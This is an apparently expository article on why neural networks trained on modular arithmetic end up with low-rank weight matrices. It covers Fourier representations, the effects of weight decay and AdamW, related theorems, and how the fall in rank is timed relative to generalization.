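Each number needs both a cosine and a sine. A cosine alone doesn't distinguish 3 from 4 modulo 7, because they are mirror images on the circle and both have a cosine of −0.901. In the embedding, each frequency therefore takes two terms, cos(wa) times a fixed vector of 128 numbers and sin(wa) times another, which together form a matrix of rank 2. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal over the p numbers, so F frequencies give a rank of 2F, as long as the network writes them to independent directions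 of the residual stream. The same count applies at the output, where W_out writes cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) and W_U reads them.

In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers that generalized, an average of 4.2 frequencies hold 90% of the embedding's Fourier power (its sum of squares, split by frequency). Each frequency uses two directions, so we would expect a rank of about 8.4.

| Matrix | What it handles | Predicted rank | Measured d_0.99 |
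|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | cosine and sine of each number | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| W_out | cosine and sine of the sum | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| W_U | cosine and sine of the sum | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| W_in | output of the attention layer | – | 13.0 |

The prediction is good for the first three matrices. W_in needs more than two directions per frequency, probably because some of the multiplication happens before it. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, two of the four attention heads computed approximate products of cosines and sines at a particular frequency, and the other two strengthened the original embeddings. If Mehendale and Chopra's networks work similarly, W_in has to read some of these products as well as the original coordinates. The attention output matrix W_O, which writes what W_in reads, needs 12.8 directions, which is consistent with this explanation.

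Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network depends on these directions. When they projected the activity of the 512 hidden units onto the ten directions they had used to rebuild the output map, the loss fell by half, so the rest of the activity had only been adding noise. When they removed the ten directions and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Most of the hidden units are also specialized, with a single frequency accounting for more than 85% of the variance in activity for 433 of the 512.

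McCracken and colleagues describe two ways that transformers multiply, the "clock" and the "pizza", both from earlier work. In the clock, the position after attention is already at the angle w(a + b). In the pizza, attention averages the two embeddings. The midpoint between two points on a circle lies on the line through the center at half the sum of their angles, and the MLP has to recover the sum from there. Both versions start from the cosine and sine of each number, so the embedding needs two directions per frequency.

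A low-rank circle can be hard to spot with Fourier analysis if the numbers are in the wrong order. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers modulo 97 and found a few strong frequencies for addition, but all frequencies at about equal strength for multiplication. Multiplication may still need only a low-rank embedding. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, and 2 × 6 becomes 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 5. A network could arrange the numbers on a circle by exponent, which again takes two directions. A Fourier analysis in the usual order 1, 2, 3, … would show the circle's power spread evenly over every frequency. Rank is the safer measure here because the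 singular values are the same in any order.

### Why memorized pairs take more directions

Suppose that we write the score of one particular answer c for every a and b in a 97-by-97 grid. Under the Fourier algorithm, one frequency fills the grid with

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a − c)) cos(wb) − sin(w(a − c)) sin(wb)

Each term on the right is a function of a times a function of b, so the grid for one frequency has rank 2, and four frequencies give rank 8. A grid of unrelated random scores has rank 97, and its eight strongest directions account for only about a quarter of its sum of squares.

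A network that memorizes is closer to the random case. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, points out that there are p^(p²) ways to fill a p-by-p table with numbers from 0 to p − 1, and that a network can't generalize on the overwhelming majority of them because the entries follow no rule. Until a network has found the rule for addition, its 2,822 training pairs are effectively as arbitrary as entries in one of those tables. Knowing 12 + 50 doesn't help with 13 + 50, so no small set of waves would give the right answers for thousands of pairs at once. Nanda and colleagues likewise expected a memorized solution to spread over all frequencies.

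This argument concerns what a network can do easily, and it doesn't prove that memorization needs high rank. With large and very finely tuned weights, a network could probably store many arbitrary pairs in few directions. The transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained didn't do this. The table shows d_out at the end of training for the seven runs that memorized without generalizing. It compares these values with the average over 29 runs that generalized, measured 3,000 steps after their onset.

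| Matrix | Directions available | Memorized only | Generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | 97 | 23–38 | 8.6 |
| W_in | 128 | 26–37 | 13.8 |
| W_out | 128 | 48–69 | 9.0 |
| W_U | 98 | 53–83 | 8.9 |

Six of the seven memorizing runs had weaker weight decay, which alone leaves more directions. The seventh is the fairest comparison because it had the same weight decay as the runs that generalized. Its direction counts were 23, 26, 49 and 55, about two to six times those of the generalized networks. The gap is largest in W_out and W_U. This may be because, without a rule, each answer has its own unrelated list of pairs and so needs output weights that share little with those of other answers.

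### The same task at nearly full rank

Mehendale and Chopra's attention-free MLP also reaches 100% test accuracy with cosine waves, but its first layer, W_1, spreads 99% of its Fourier power over about 45 of the 48 frequencies. W_1 has a d_out of 122 to 127.

Each frequency also takes more directions in this network than in the transformer. The transformer passes a and b through the same embedding, while W_1 has separate columns for the two numbers, so each frequency takes four directions: a cosine and a sine for a, and another pair for b. All 48 frequencies would take 192 directions, more than the 128 hidden units allow, but 4.2 frequencies would take only about 17, so most of the difference comes from the number of frequencies.

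Gromov had already written down, by hand, weights that solve the task in this type of network. Each hidden unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b of the same frequency and squares the result. With A and B for the two angles, including a phase shift for each wave,

(cos A + cos B)² = cos² A + cos² B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Only the cos(A + B) term is useful. Gromov set the phase of each unit's output weights to the sum of its two input phases, so the useful terms from different units add up. The phases are otherwise random, so the unwanted terms mostly cancel. Summed over all frequencies, the useful terms give a high score to the correct answer and the same lower score to every other answer, as in the last column of the modulo-7 table. Gromov found that ordinary gradient descent and AdamW both reach solutions close to this one. A wider hidden layer adds more copies of the same frequencies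 with different phases, which improves the cancellation.

A few frequencies would be enough to get the answers right, but the MLP keeps all of them, partly because its mean-squared-error targets contain every frequency in equal strength. The constant part of a target holds 1/97 of its sum of squares and each frequency holds 2/97, so leaving out one frequency gives an error of √(2/97), or 14%. With only four of the 48 frequencies, the error would be √(88/97), or 95%. Cross-entropy is less strict because it doesn't require the wrong answers to have equal scores.

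The loss does not fully explain why the transformer uses fewer directions than the MLP. An MLP trained with cross-entropy still ends with a d_out of 70 to 81, compared with 13 for W_in in the transformer. When Mehendale and Chopra also matched the transformer's rate of weight decay, the MLP's d_out rose to 118. They conclude that the architecture is responsible.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, offer an explanation of how the frequencies spread that doesn't depend on mean-squared error. They trained a network with one-hot inputs, 512 hidden units and cross-entropy on addition modulo 23. Every hidden unit settled on one frequency, and together the units covered all 11. A unit's initial random weights contain a little of each frequency. They proved, for a simplified version with squared activations, that the frequency with the largest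 initial strength and the best-aligned phases grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit. Which frequency this is depends on the unit's starting weights, so different units end up with different frequencies. Within each frequency, the phases spread evenly around the circle, and the errors of individual units cancel.

A rough calculation suggests this could explain the number of frequencies in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP. If each of 128 hidden units picked one of 48 frequencies at random, about 45 frequencies would get at least one unit, and the measured number is 45.2. For addition modulo 113, which has 56 frequencies, the same calculation gives 50 and the measured number is 53. The agreement may be partly luck, since the measured numbers count only the frequencies that hold 99% of the power, and the loss also favours an even spread.

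A trainable layer between the one-hot inputs and the hidden units seems to determine whether a network uses few directions. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn all the frequencies, in line with earlier proofs that using every frequency gives the largest possible margin. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cut the number sharply. Their result concerns frequencies, but Truong measured rank in MLPs with a learned embedding, on addition modulo 59. In the runs that generalized fastest, which held the overall size of the weights fixed, the squared variant of effective rank fell from about 50 to about 7 by the end of training. With ordinary weight decay, the median final value was 18, still well below the maximum of 59. So a network without attention can end up with a low-rank embedding, and learning every frequency shouldn't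 be taken as a property of MLPs in general.

The number of frequencies does not predict d_0.99 well in the one-hot MLP. For addition and multiplication modulo 97, d_0.99 is 89 to 90, close to the value of about 90 given by the transformer's rule of two directions per frequency. This match is probably a coincidence, since each frequency should require four directions in this network. For addition modulo 113, the same rule gives 105.5, but d_0.99 is 85.5.

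### A recurrent network with six frequencies

If a trainable embedding is what matters for finding low-rank solutions, other architectures with one should find them too. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the pairs as training data. A recurrent network has no attention. It reads its input one symbol at a time and, after each symbol, updates a hidden state, which here is a list of 256 numbers. This network has a learned embedding, a matrix from the embedding to the hidden state, a matrix from the old hidden state to the new one, and an unembedding.

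The trained network used six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. The embedding, the input matrix and the unembedding each needed 12 directions for 100% accuracy, two per frequency. The matrix from one hidden state to the next needed 32. Rangamani doesn't explain the higher number, but this matrix does more than the others, since it carries *a* forward until *b* arrives and then helps to combine them. When Rangamani kept only the directions outside these sets, accuracy fell to chance. Other runs, trained on up to 70% of the pairs, used six to eight frequencies, and the rank of the first three matrices was always twice the number of frequencies.

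In the unembedding, the 12 singular directions came in pairs, each dominated by one frequency. The embedding's directions did not pair up this way, and the strongest one mixed frequencies 47 and 29. This mixing may still fit the Fourier account. When several singular values are nearly equal, the SVD can return almost any rotated set of directions within the same subspace, so individual directions may look mixed even if the subspace is made up of single-frequency waves.

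Rangamani then deleted frequencies from the unembedding. Without any one of the six, accuracy stayed between 99.4% and 100%. Deleting several had a much larger effect:

| Frequencies deleted | Frequencies left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 4 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 3 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 2 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 1 | 6.2% |
| all six | 0 | 0.9% |

The network therefore has more frequencies than it needs, and the rank of 12 depends on requiring exactly 100% accuracy. Deleting the weakest frequency leaves ten directions and at least 99.4% accuracy, so d_0.99 for the unembedding would be at most ten.

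In principle, one frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest score. But the next-highest score is then only 0.15% lower, so slight irregularities in the output weights can change the prediction. This is probably why accuracy drops to 6.2%.

In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, removing any one of the five key frequencies clearly raised the loss. The two results are compatible because loss rises as soon as the correct answer's lead over the other answers shrinks, while accuracy falls only when that lead is gone.

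## What pushes weights towards low rank?

In the transformer, weight decay is the main cause of low rank. It erases the random starting weights, and after that a direction lasts only if gradients keep renewing it. Once the network has learned the Fourier algorithm, gradients renew few directions. In the attention-free MLP, rank falls much less and only long after the network has generalized, and weight decay hinders the fall. Some theorems also connect training to low rank, but most assume conditions that the modular-addition experiments don't meet.

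### Forgetting the starting weights

If η is the learning rate, λ the decay setting and U the gradient-based update at each step, AdamW's weights after T steps are

W_T = (1 − ηλ)^T W₀ + U_T + (1 − ηλ) U_{T−1} + (1 − ηλ)² U_{T−2} + …

In the standard transformer 1 − ηλ is 0.999, so the contributions of the starting weights W₀ and of each past update halve every 693 steps. The weights level off at 1,000u in a direction that gets a steady update of u per step, and decay to zero in any direction that gets no updates.

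Weight decay alone leaves the effective rank unchanged, as an experiment by Mehendale and Chopra shows. They continued training three MLPs from step 20,000 with plain gradient descent, at a learning rate so low that the gradient barely moved the weights. After 80,000 steps, the size of W_1 (the square root of its sum of squares) had dropped from 726 to 326, as it would under decay alone. The effective rank was 115.1 both before and after.

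So the rank falls only if the updates cover fewer directions than the starting weights did, as they do in the transformer. The effective rank of W_in drops to about 60% of its initial value in the first few thousand steps, whether or not the network later generalizes. Runs with weaker decay confirm that this first drop comes from the starting weights decaying away. The table tracks the number of directions that hold 99% of the energy of W_in in the seven transformers that memorized without generalizing.

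| Decay setting | Starting weights left at step 5,000 | Directions at step 5,000 | Starting weights left at step 25,000 | Directions at step 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 113 | 8% | 81–84 |
| 0.3 | 22% | 92 | 0.06% | 73–77 |
| 1.0 | 0.7% | 75 | almost none | 68 |

At step 5,000, the number of directions W_in uses tracks how much of its random initialization is left. That no longer explains the number at step 25,000, when a weight decay of 0.3 has removed almost all of the starting weights but W_in still uses more than 70 directions. Those directions must come from recent updates, which suggests that storing thousands of unrelated pairs keeps producing gradients in many directions at once.

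Forgetting the starting weights therefore reduces W_in from nearly full rank to about 70 directions, but a generalized network has only 18, so something else must remove the rest. The most likely explanation is that the gradients change. Once the Fourier algorithm gives the right answers on the training pairs, little error remains, so the gradients do little to renew the memorized solution. Weight decay then removes that solution at 0.1% per step, the same rate at which it removed the starting weights. Nanda and colleagues called this phase cleanup.

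The key matrices W_K show forgetting most clearly. In each head, only the query from the "=" position matters. The gradient of W_K can change the keys only along that query, so it has rank one per head. With four heads, the gradient renews only four directions. In the memorizing runs with decay settings of 0.3 and 1.0, W_K ends up with exactly four directions. At 0.1, where 8% of the starting weights remain, it has 18 or 19.

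In the attention-free MLP, where decay is a hundred times slower, about 88% of the starting weights are left at the onset, so forgetting can't have narrowed the matrix much by then. (Networks that rescale their weights to a fixed size are a special case, since decay then changes only a length that the rescaling restores.)

### Weight decay on a product of two matrices

Weight decay pulls a single weight matrix towards zero in proportion to its size. It therefore pulls only weakly on a weak direction, and a direction with even slight support from the training data keeps some strength. This changes when the network uses two matrices only through their product, as attention does with W_Q and W_K.

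Penalizing the squares of two numbers amounts to penalizing the absolute value of their product. Suppose that a network needs ab = 9 and the penalty is (a² + b²)/2. Choosing 9 and 1 gives a penalty of 41, while choosing 3 and 3 gives 9. For any fixed product, the penalty is smallest when the factors have equal size, and its minimum is exactly |ab|.

The same holds for matrices, with the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) in place of the absolute value:

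smallest possible (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2 with AB = W equals σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) gives a short proof that, for any factors with AB = W, the penalty (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2 is at least the sum of W's singular values. If W = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, this sum is the trace of UᵀABV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the trace is at most ‖A‖‖B‖, which is at most (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2. The factors A = U√Σ and B = √ΣVᵀ attain this minimum because the squared norm of each equals the sum of the singular values.

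To see why this favours low rank, suppose the loss is half the squared distance between W and a target matrix with singular values 4, 1 and 0.3, and the decay strength is 0.5. The table shows the singular values that minimize the loss plus the penalty.

| Target | Decay on W itself | Decay on two factors of W |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.67 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 |

Weight decay on W divides every singular value by 1.5 and leaves the rank at 3. Weight decay on the factors subtracts 0.5 from each singular value, stopping at zero, so the smallest one becomes zero and the rank falls to 2.

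Training has to balance the two factors for this to work. Plain gradient descent with weight decay does so because it shrinks the mismatch AᵀA − BBᵀ exponentially, whatever the loss is. The balance also appears in practice. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) reports that, in image classifiers with each layer written as a product, the penalty on the factors stayed almost equal to the nuclear norm throughout training, for a variety of ranks and starting weights. It also reports that penalizing the squared size of the product instead gave better models, so the pull towards low rank does not explain why those networks performed well.

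AdamW weakens the argument, because it rescales each weight's gradient but not the decay. Under plain gradient descent, a direction shrinks to zero if its gradient is too weak to match the decay. Under AdamW, a weak but consistent gradient can move a weight as far as a strong one. In practice, each entry of a matrix mixes many directions, so the strong ones still dominate its gradient, but AdamW doesn't minimize the loss plus a nuclear norm. The inequality still holds, since it concerns only the sizes of the matrices, but we can't use it to infer the rank that training ends with.

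Modular addition is a limited test of the nuclear-norm effect. The obvious product to check, W_Q W_Kᵀ, would have rank one in each head even without this effect, for the architectural reason above. The product of W_V and W_O would be more informative, but Mehendale and Chopra measured the two matrices separately.

Better evidence comes from transformers in which W_in was replaced by a product AB with no limit on its rank. These networks generalized, and the product ended with an effective rank between 8 and 12. Going by the reported percentage falls, an ordinary W_in ends at about 30. In a network with strong decay and AdamW, using a product therefore lowered the rank well below what forgetting and cleanup achieve. A product also changes how fast each direction grows, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the penalty.

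### How far the mini-batch theorems reach

*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) proves the most general theorem on the subject. The theorem makes no assumption about the data and applies to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of training examples. The argument makes the idea of forgetting precise in three steps.

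1. For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column of error signals times a row of inputs, so it has rank one. A batch of B examples gives a gradient of rank at most B.
2. Decay makes old updates negligible. After n steps, the matrix is a shrunken copy of its earlier self plus n recent updates, and those updates together have rank at most nB.
3. Choosing n large enough makes the shrunken copy as small as desired. The trained matrix, scaled to size 1, then lies within ε of a matrix of rank at most

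B ln(2/ε) / (2μλ)

where μ is the learning rate and 2μλ is the fraction by which decay shrinks the weights per step. For layers that process several patches of one input, such as convolutions, the bound is multiplied by the number of patches. The proof also assumes that the size of the matrix settles down.

The bound doesn't depend on the network's width, so a wide enough layer must end up with less than full rank, but the required width can be large. In the example Galanti and colleagues chose to show that the bound can restrict the rank, the layers have 10,000 units, the batches have six examples, and the shrinkage is 0.16% per step. The rank is at most about 7,100 with ε = 0.3, but with ε = 0.1 the bound rises to about 11,200, which is above the full rank of 10,000 and therefore no restriction. They acknowledge that the bound is generally loose.

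For the modular-addition transformer, the bound is too loose to constrain the rank. Each training step uses all 2,822 pairs and decay shrinks the weights by 0.1%, so with ε = 0.1 the bound is 2,822 × 3.0/0.001, or about 8.5 million, for a matrix of rank at most 128. Training on one pair at a time would still give a bound of 3,000. To bring that below 128, decay would have to shrink the weights by 2.3% per step, about eight times the rate at which one version of the MLP stops learning. The proof also doesn't cover AdamW, which can raise the rank of an update by dividing each entry by its own scale.

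The theorem predicts that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lower the rank. Galanti and colleagues confirmed these trends for image classifiers, mainly a standard 18-layer network, by counting singular values above a small fraction of the matrix's size. Without weight decay, batch size made little difference to the rank. They judged the effect on generalization to be marginal. The bound is still far too loose to explain the actual ranks. In modular addition, W_in gets down to 13 useful directions without mini-batches, so small batches aren't necessary for low rank.

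The number of examples gives a poor bound on the rank here because the 2,822 gradients overlap. Each gradient has the layer's input as a factor, so if the inputs to W_in stay within a small subspace, plain gradient descent can only update W_in on that subspace, however many examples there are. Mehendale and Chopra compared the 11 leading directions that attention writes with the 11 that W_in reads. The overlap was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.25 for random subspaces. Low rank in one layer can therefore limit the rank of the next. But the overlap was just as high in networks that never generalized, whose W_in kept about 70 directions or more, so matching leading directions aren't enough to make a matrix low-rank.

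Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, proved a much stronger result, but it requires much stronger assumptions. They considered a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output, trained with squared error and weight decay. They assumed that the gradient, including the weight decay term, is nearly zero on every batch of a fixed size that is at least two and smaller than the training set. The first weight matrix is then close to a matrix of rank two, or of rank one if the decay strength is the same for all examples.

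The proof compares two batches that differ in one example. If both batches have zero gradient, the two swapped examples must contribute the same gradient. Since any two examples can be swapped, all of them contribute the same matrix R, which has rank one. The decay term has to cancel R, so the weights are a multiple of R.

Full-batch training has only one batch, so it can't be swapped for another. The total gradient can be zero even when the individual gradients are not, because they can cancel. Modular addition also needs a first matrix of rank at least two, because even one frequency requires both a cosine and a sine. A network that met the assumption would have a first matrix of too low a rank to do modular addition.

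The experiments of Chen and colleagues support the general trend more than they support the theorem. On a housing-price dataset with eight features, the first matrix could have rank at most eight. Its stable rank came close to 1 at decay strengths of 0.1 and 1, but the matrix stayed almost full-rank at 0.01 and below. Under the theorem, the matrix's distance from a rank-one matrix is at most 2B/μ times the largest batch gradient, where μ is now the decay strength. With batches of 16, a decay strength of 1 and batch gradients of up to about 12, this limit is 384. That is larger than the initial size of the whole matrix, which is at most about 128, so the theorem permits any rank here.

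### Faster growth of strong directions

Low rank can also arise without any erasure, if a few directions grow much faster than the rest. The theory comes from deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with nothing nonlinear in between. Arora and colleagues worked out in 2019 how the singular values of the product change under gradient descent with very small steps. For N matrices, each singular value σ grows at the rate

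dσ/dt = N σ^(2 − 2/N) s

where s measures how quickly the loss would fall if σ increased. With one matrix, the rate is just s and doesn't depend on σ. With two, it is 2σs, so of two directions that are equally useful, one that starts ten times as strong grows ten times as fast. With three matrices, it grows about 21 times as fast.

Adding weight decay of strength λ to the case of two matrices gives

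dσ/dt = 2σ(s − λ)

A direction grows if its usefulness s exceeds λ and otherwise shrinks exponentially towards zero. This is the same nuclear-norm effect, viewed over the course of training. For a single matrix, by contrast, the equation is dσ/dt = s − λσ, so every direction with positive s settles at s/λ instead of vanishing.

The derivation requires the layers to start out balanced, with the output directions of each matrix lined up with the input directions of the next. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, checked this in networks for images, speech and text. Large singular values grew disproportionately, but the alignment between neighbouring layers was weak, so the growth there can't come from exactly the mechanism in the theory. In a modular-addition transformer, some alignment between the embedding and the first attention matrix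 developed, starting early in training. But the transformer developed neither low-rank weights nor generalization without enough weight decay, so unequal growth alone evidently doesn't lower the rank of its matrices.

The same kind of growth can make the rank go up. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, studied networks whose weights start very close to zero. For their proofs they made all the attention matrices diagonal, so that the network depends on products uv of single numbers. The two numbers then obey

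du/dt = v g and dv/dt = u g

where g is the slope of the loss, with its sign reversed. It follows that u² − v² never changes, and that u + v grows exponentially at rate g. While all the weights are tiny, g is almost constant, so each pair has its own fixed growth rate.

Suppose two pairs start at 0.0001 with growth rates 1 and 0.8. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached 0.16. If both start at 10⁻¹⁶, the second has reached only 0.0006 by then. With a small enough start, one direction finishes growing before the next becomes noticeable. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly as the new direction takes effect, and then stays flat until the next one does. The rank rises by at most one per stage.

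Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained ordinary image transformers and a GPT-2 language model, with Adam and without diagonal matrices. They measured the stable rank of the change in W_K W_Qᵀ and W_V W_Oᵀ since initialization. It rose gradually but stayed low compared with that of the random starting weights. Smaller starting weights gave lower ranks. The proof doesn't cover the modular-addition transformer, which uses ReLU, Adam and cross-entropy, a loss that can push the weights to grow without limit.

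Rank can rise in one study and fall in another because the starting weights differ in size. A matrix that starts near zero gains directions as it learns. The modular-addition transformer starts from random weights of ordinary size, which already fill every direction. Its useful directions may well grow one after another, but its rank can't fall until weight decay has removed the random weights around them. Subtracting the starting weights, as Boix-Adserà and colleagues did, removes most of this randomness as long as the weights have decayed little.

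The rank does rise in one experiment on modular addition, where Mehendale and Chopra wrote the MLP's W_1 as a product AB, again with no limit on the rank. The effective rank fell from 93 to 77 in roughly the first 350 steps, rose to 106 at the onset, and fell again to 91 by step 8,000. In the ordinary MLP it stayed between 114 and 117 until the onset. If a few directions grow first and others catch up, the rank should dip early and then rise. Weight decay is too weak in this network for the nuclear-norm effect to matter much, so faster growth of the strong directions is the more likely cause.

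### Late growth in the attention-free MLP

The ordinary MLP has no such product in its first layer, and its effective rank falls only after it has generalized, as the leading directions grow faster than the rest. Mehendale and Chopra traced this growth to a constant in the optimizer that normally doesn't matter.

That constant is the ε in AdamW's update, which is the learning rate times m/(√v + ε), where m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square. Here ε is 10⁻⁸. Usually √v is much larger than ε and about as large as m, so the fraction is close to 1 and the size of the gradient cancels out. By step 20,000, the MLP's gradients are so small that √v is below ε for 87% of the weights, and by step 100,000 this is true for practically all of them. The fraction is then close to m/ε, and AdamW behaves like ordinary gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.001/10⁻⁸,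 or 100,000.

Even a tiny gradient moves the weights when it is multiplied by 100,000. At step 20,000, the correct answer's output is typically 0.60 and its target is 1, so the network can lower its loss by growing its weights. The downhill direction increasingly aligns with the weights, as the cosine between them rises from 0.19 to 0.89. The share of W_1's squared gradient in the 65 strongest directions also rises, from 43% to 87%. Those directions grow until weight decay nearly balances the gradient's push.

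Mehendale and Chopra tested this account by training each of three networks from step 20,000 to step 100,000 with different optimizers, adjusted to have the same decay per step. For SGD with momentum, the learning rate in the table includes the extra push from momentum.

| Optimizer | Effective learning rate | Largest singular value of W_1 | Effective rank of W_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | – | 111 | 115.1 |
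| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 85 | 117.8 |
| Gradient descent | 1,000 | 85 | 117.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ (original) | 100,000 | 203 | 104.8 |
| Gradient descent | 100,000 | 148 | 108.3 |
| SGD with momentum | 100,000 | 216 | 103.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁹ | up to 1,000,000 | 318 | 94.7 |

At an effective rate of 1,000, AdamW and gradient descent give the same result, and the rank rises slightly. At 100,000, gradient descent reproduces most of the fall in rank, and SGD with momentum reproduces all of it. Test accuracy was 100% in every run, so changing one constant can make the rank fall instead of rise without changing test accuracy.

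Weight decay reduces this late fall. Without decay, the effective rank dropped by 14.9% from its peak, compared with 9.7% at the usual setting of 0.01, 2.2% at 0.05 and 0.5% at 0.1. Decay limits how far the leading directions can outgrow the rest. This reverses the pattern in the transformer and the image classifiers, where stronger decay is linked to lower rank. The effective rank also falls by 14% to 17% in MLPs that use ReLU or GELU (a smoothed ReLU) instead of squaring, so the decline isn't specific to squared units.

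### Too much weight decay

The reversal continues in the MLP trained with cross-entropy at a learning rate of 0.01, up to a decay setting of 0.1. The MLP's final effective rank rose from 71 at a setting of 0.01 to 99 at 0.03 and 116 at 0.1. At 0.3, the rank collapsed to 1 and the MLP did no better than guessing.

The sudden change comes from the network's architecture. Its outputs depend on W_2 times the square of a signal from W_1, so when all the weights halve, the gradient falls to a quarter or less while the shrinkage from weight decay only halves. Once the weights are small enough, decay shrinks them faster than the gradient can grow them, and the imbalance keeps increasing. AdamW postpones this by rescaling small gradients, but the rescaling stops working when the gradients fall below ε. The network tolerates weight decay of 0.1% per step, the same rate as in the standard transformer,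 but not 0.3%.

Over 100,000 steps, decay at 0.3% per step would shrink the starting weights by a factor of about 10¹³⁰. Standard single-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, so nothing of the starting matrix can remain. The effective rank of 1 may mean that what remains from training lies along a single direction, or it may be an artifact. A matrix of zeros has no effective rank, but a program that guards against division by zero can assign it an entropy of 0 and so report an effective rank of 1, the exponential of 0.

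## When does the rank fall?

In the standard modular-addition transformer, the rank falls twice. It drops in the first few thousand steps, as weight decay erases the random starting weights, and again around the onset of generalization. The second drop begins while test accuracy is still rising and is steepest about 900 steps after the onset. In some networks, the embedding takes more than 10,000 further steps to settle. Published accounts differ on whether the rank falls at the onset, shortly after it or long after it, mostly because they date different parts of the decline in different matrices.

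| Study | Network | Quantity | Runs | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yunis and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Entropy over full rank, all matrices | Four training settings | Falls with the validation loss |
| DeMoss and colleagues | Transformers with one or two layers | Compressed file size | Six seeds per task | Peaks at memorization, falls at generalization |
| Truong | MLP with learned embedding | Squared effective rank of the embedding | Six seeds in each of 16 settings | Settles 17,000 to 18,000 steps after 90% accuracy |
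| Truong | One-layer transformer | Effective rank of the embedding | Three seeds in each of 7 settings | Settles about 27,000 steps after 90% accuracy |
| Mehendale and Chopra | One-layer transformer | Effective rank of W_in | 29 generalizing seeds | Steepest about 900 steps after 95% accuracy |
| Mehendale and Chopra | Attention-free MLP | Effective rank of W_1 | 45 seeds over three tasks | Starts 6,300 to 6,700 steps after 95% accuracy |

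### Low rank arrives with generalization

Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with different amounts of data and weight decay. With 30% of the input pairs and a weight decay of 1, the validation loss (the loss on unseen pairs) and the rank of the weight matrices dropped together. With 30% of the pairs and no decay, neither dropped before training ended. With 90% of the pairs and no decay, the network generalized and moved towards low rank from the beginning of training. So low rank accompanied generalization whether or not there was a long delay. But Yunis and colleagues plotted whole training runs and did not measure the lag between the two changes, and a gap of 1,000 steps is easy to miss on such a plot.

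DeMoss and colleagues measured, during training, the smallest file that could hold a working version of the network after they truncated and rounded its weights. They trained transformers on four operations modulo 113, using 20% of the pairs for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division. The file grew while the network memorized, peaked around the end of memorization, and shrank as test accuracy rose. Networks trained without regularization memorized but never generalized, and their files stayed large.

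Effective rank doesn't show the same early rise, probably because it counts directions whether or not they do anything. The random starting weights have an effective rank close to the maximum, but the compression procedure can discard nearly everything in them without changing the loss much. This is because an untrained network gives every answer roughly the same probability, as does a network whose weights are all zero. By the time the network has memorized its training pairs, it needs the information in many of those directions.

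The main curves in DeMoss and colleagues' paper come from networks trained with added noise, weight decay and a penalty on the entropy of the singular values. That penalty lowers effective rank by design. The curves are good evidence that compression and generalization happen at about the same time under this training method, but weaker evidence about when rank falls if training doesn't directly penalize it.

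### Does the fall follow memorization or the onset?

Low rank appears after memorization and near the onset, so its timing could be tied to either event. Mehendale and Chopra used the large differences between random seeds to separate the two. All 29 of their generalizing transformers memorized the training pairs almost at once, but their onsets were up to 14,500 steps apart. If rank fell at a fixed delay after memorization, it would fall at about the same step in every run.

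The effective rank of W_in reaches a plateau after the early decay of the starting weights. To exclude that decay, they looked only at steps after 4,000. They then smoothed the curve over five checkpoints and found where it fell fastest. This point came an average of 905 steps after the onset, with a standard deviation of 506 steps. Its distance from memorization varied more, with a standard deviation of 4,234 steps. The timing of the steepest fall had a correlation of 0.99 with the onset, and a network that generalized 1,000 steps later also had its steepest fall about 1,000 steps later.

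The choice of measure is unlikely to have produced this result. Mehendale and Chopra defined the measure on the first 15 seeds and then trained networks with 15 new seeds. The average lag was 964 steps in the original group and 850 in the new one. They also tested the measure on artificial curves. It located a gradual drop correctly and a sudden drop 500 steps too early, so any bias makes the lag look shorter than it is.

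The fall begins well before its steepest point. On average it starts 1,888 steps before the onset, when test accuracy is 34%. In 28 of the 29 networks, test accuracy has already reached 10% by then. About 63% of the fall from the plateau comes after the onset. So in this matrix, compression is part of the transition to generalization and doesn't precede it.

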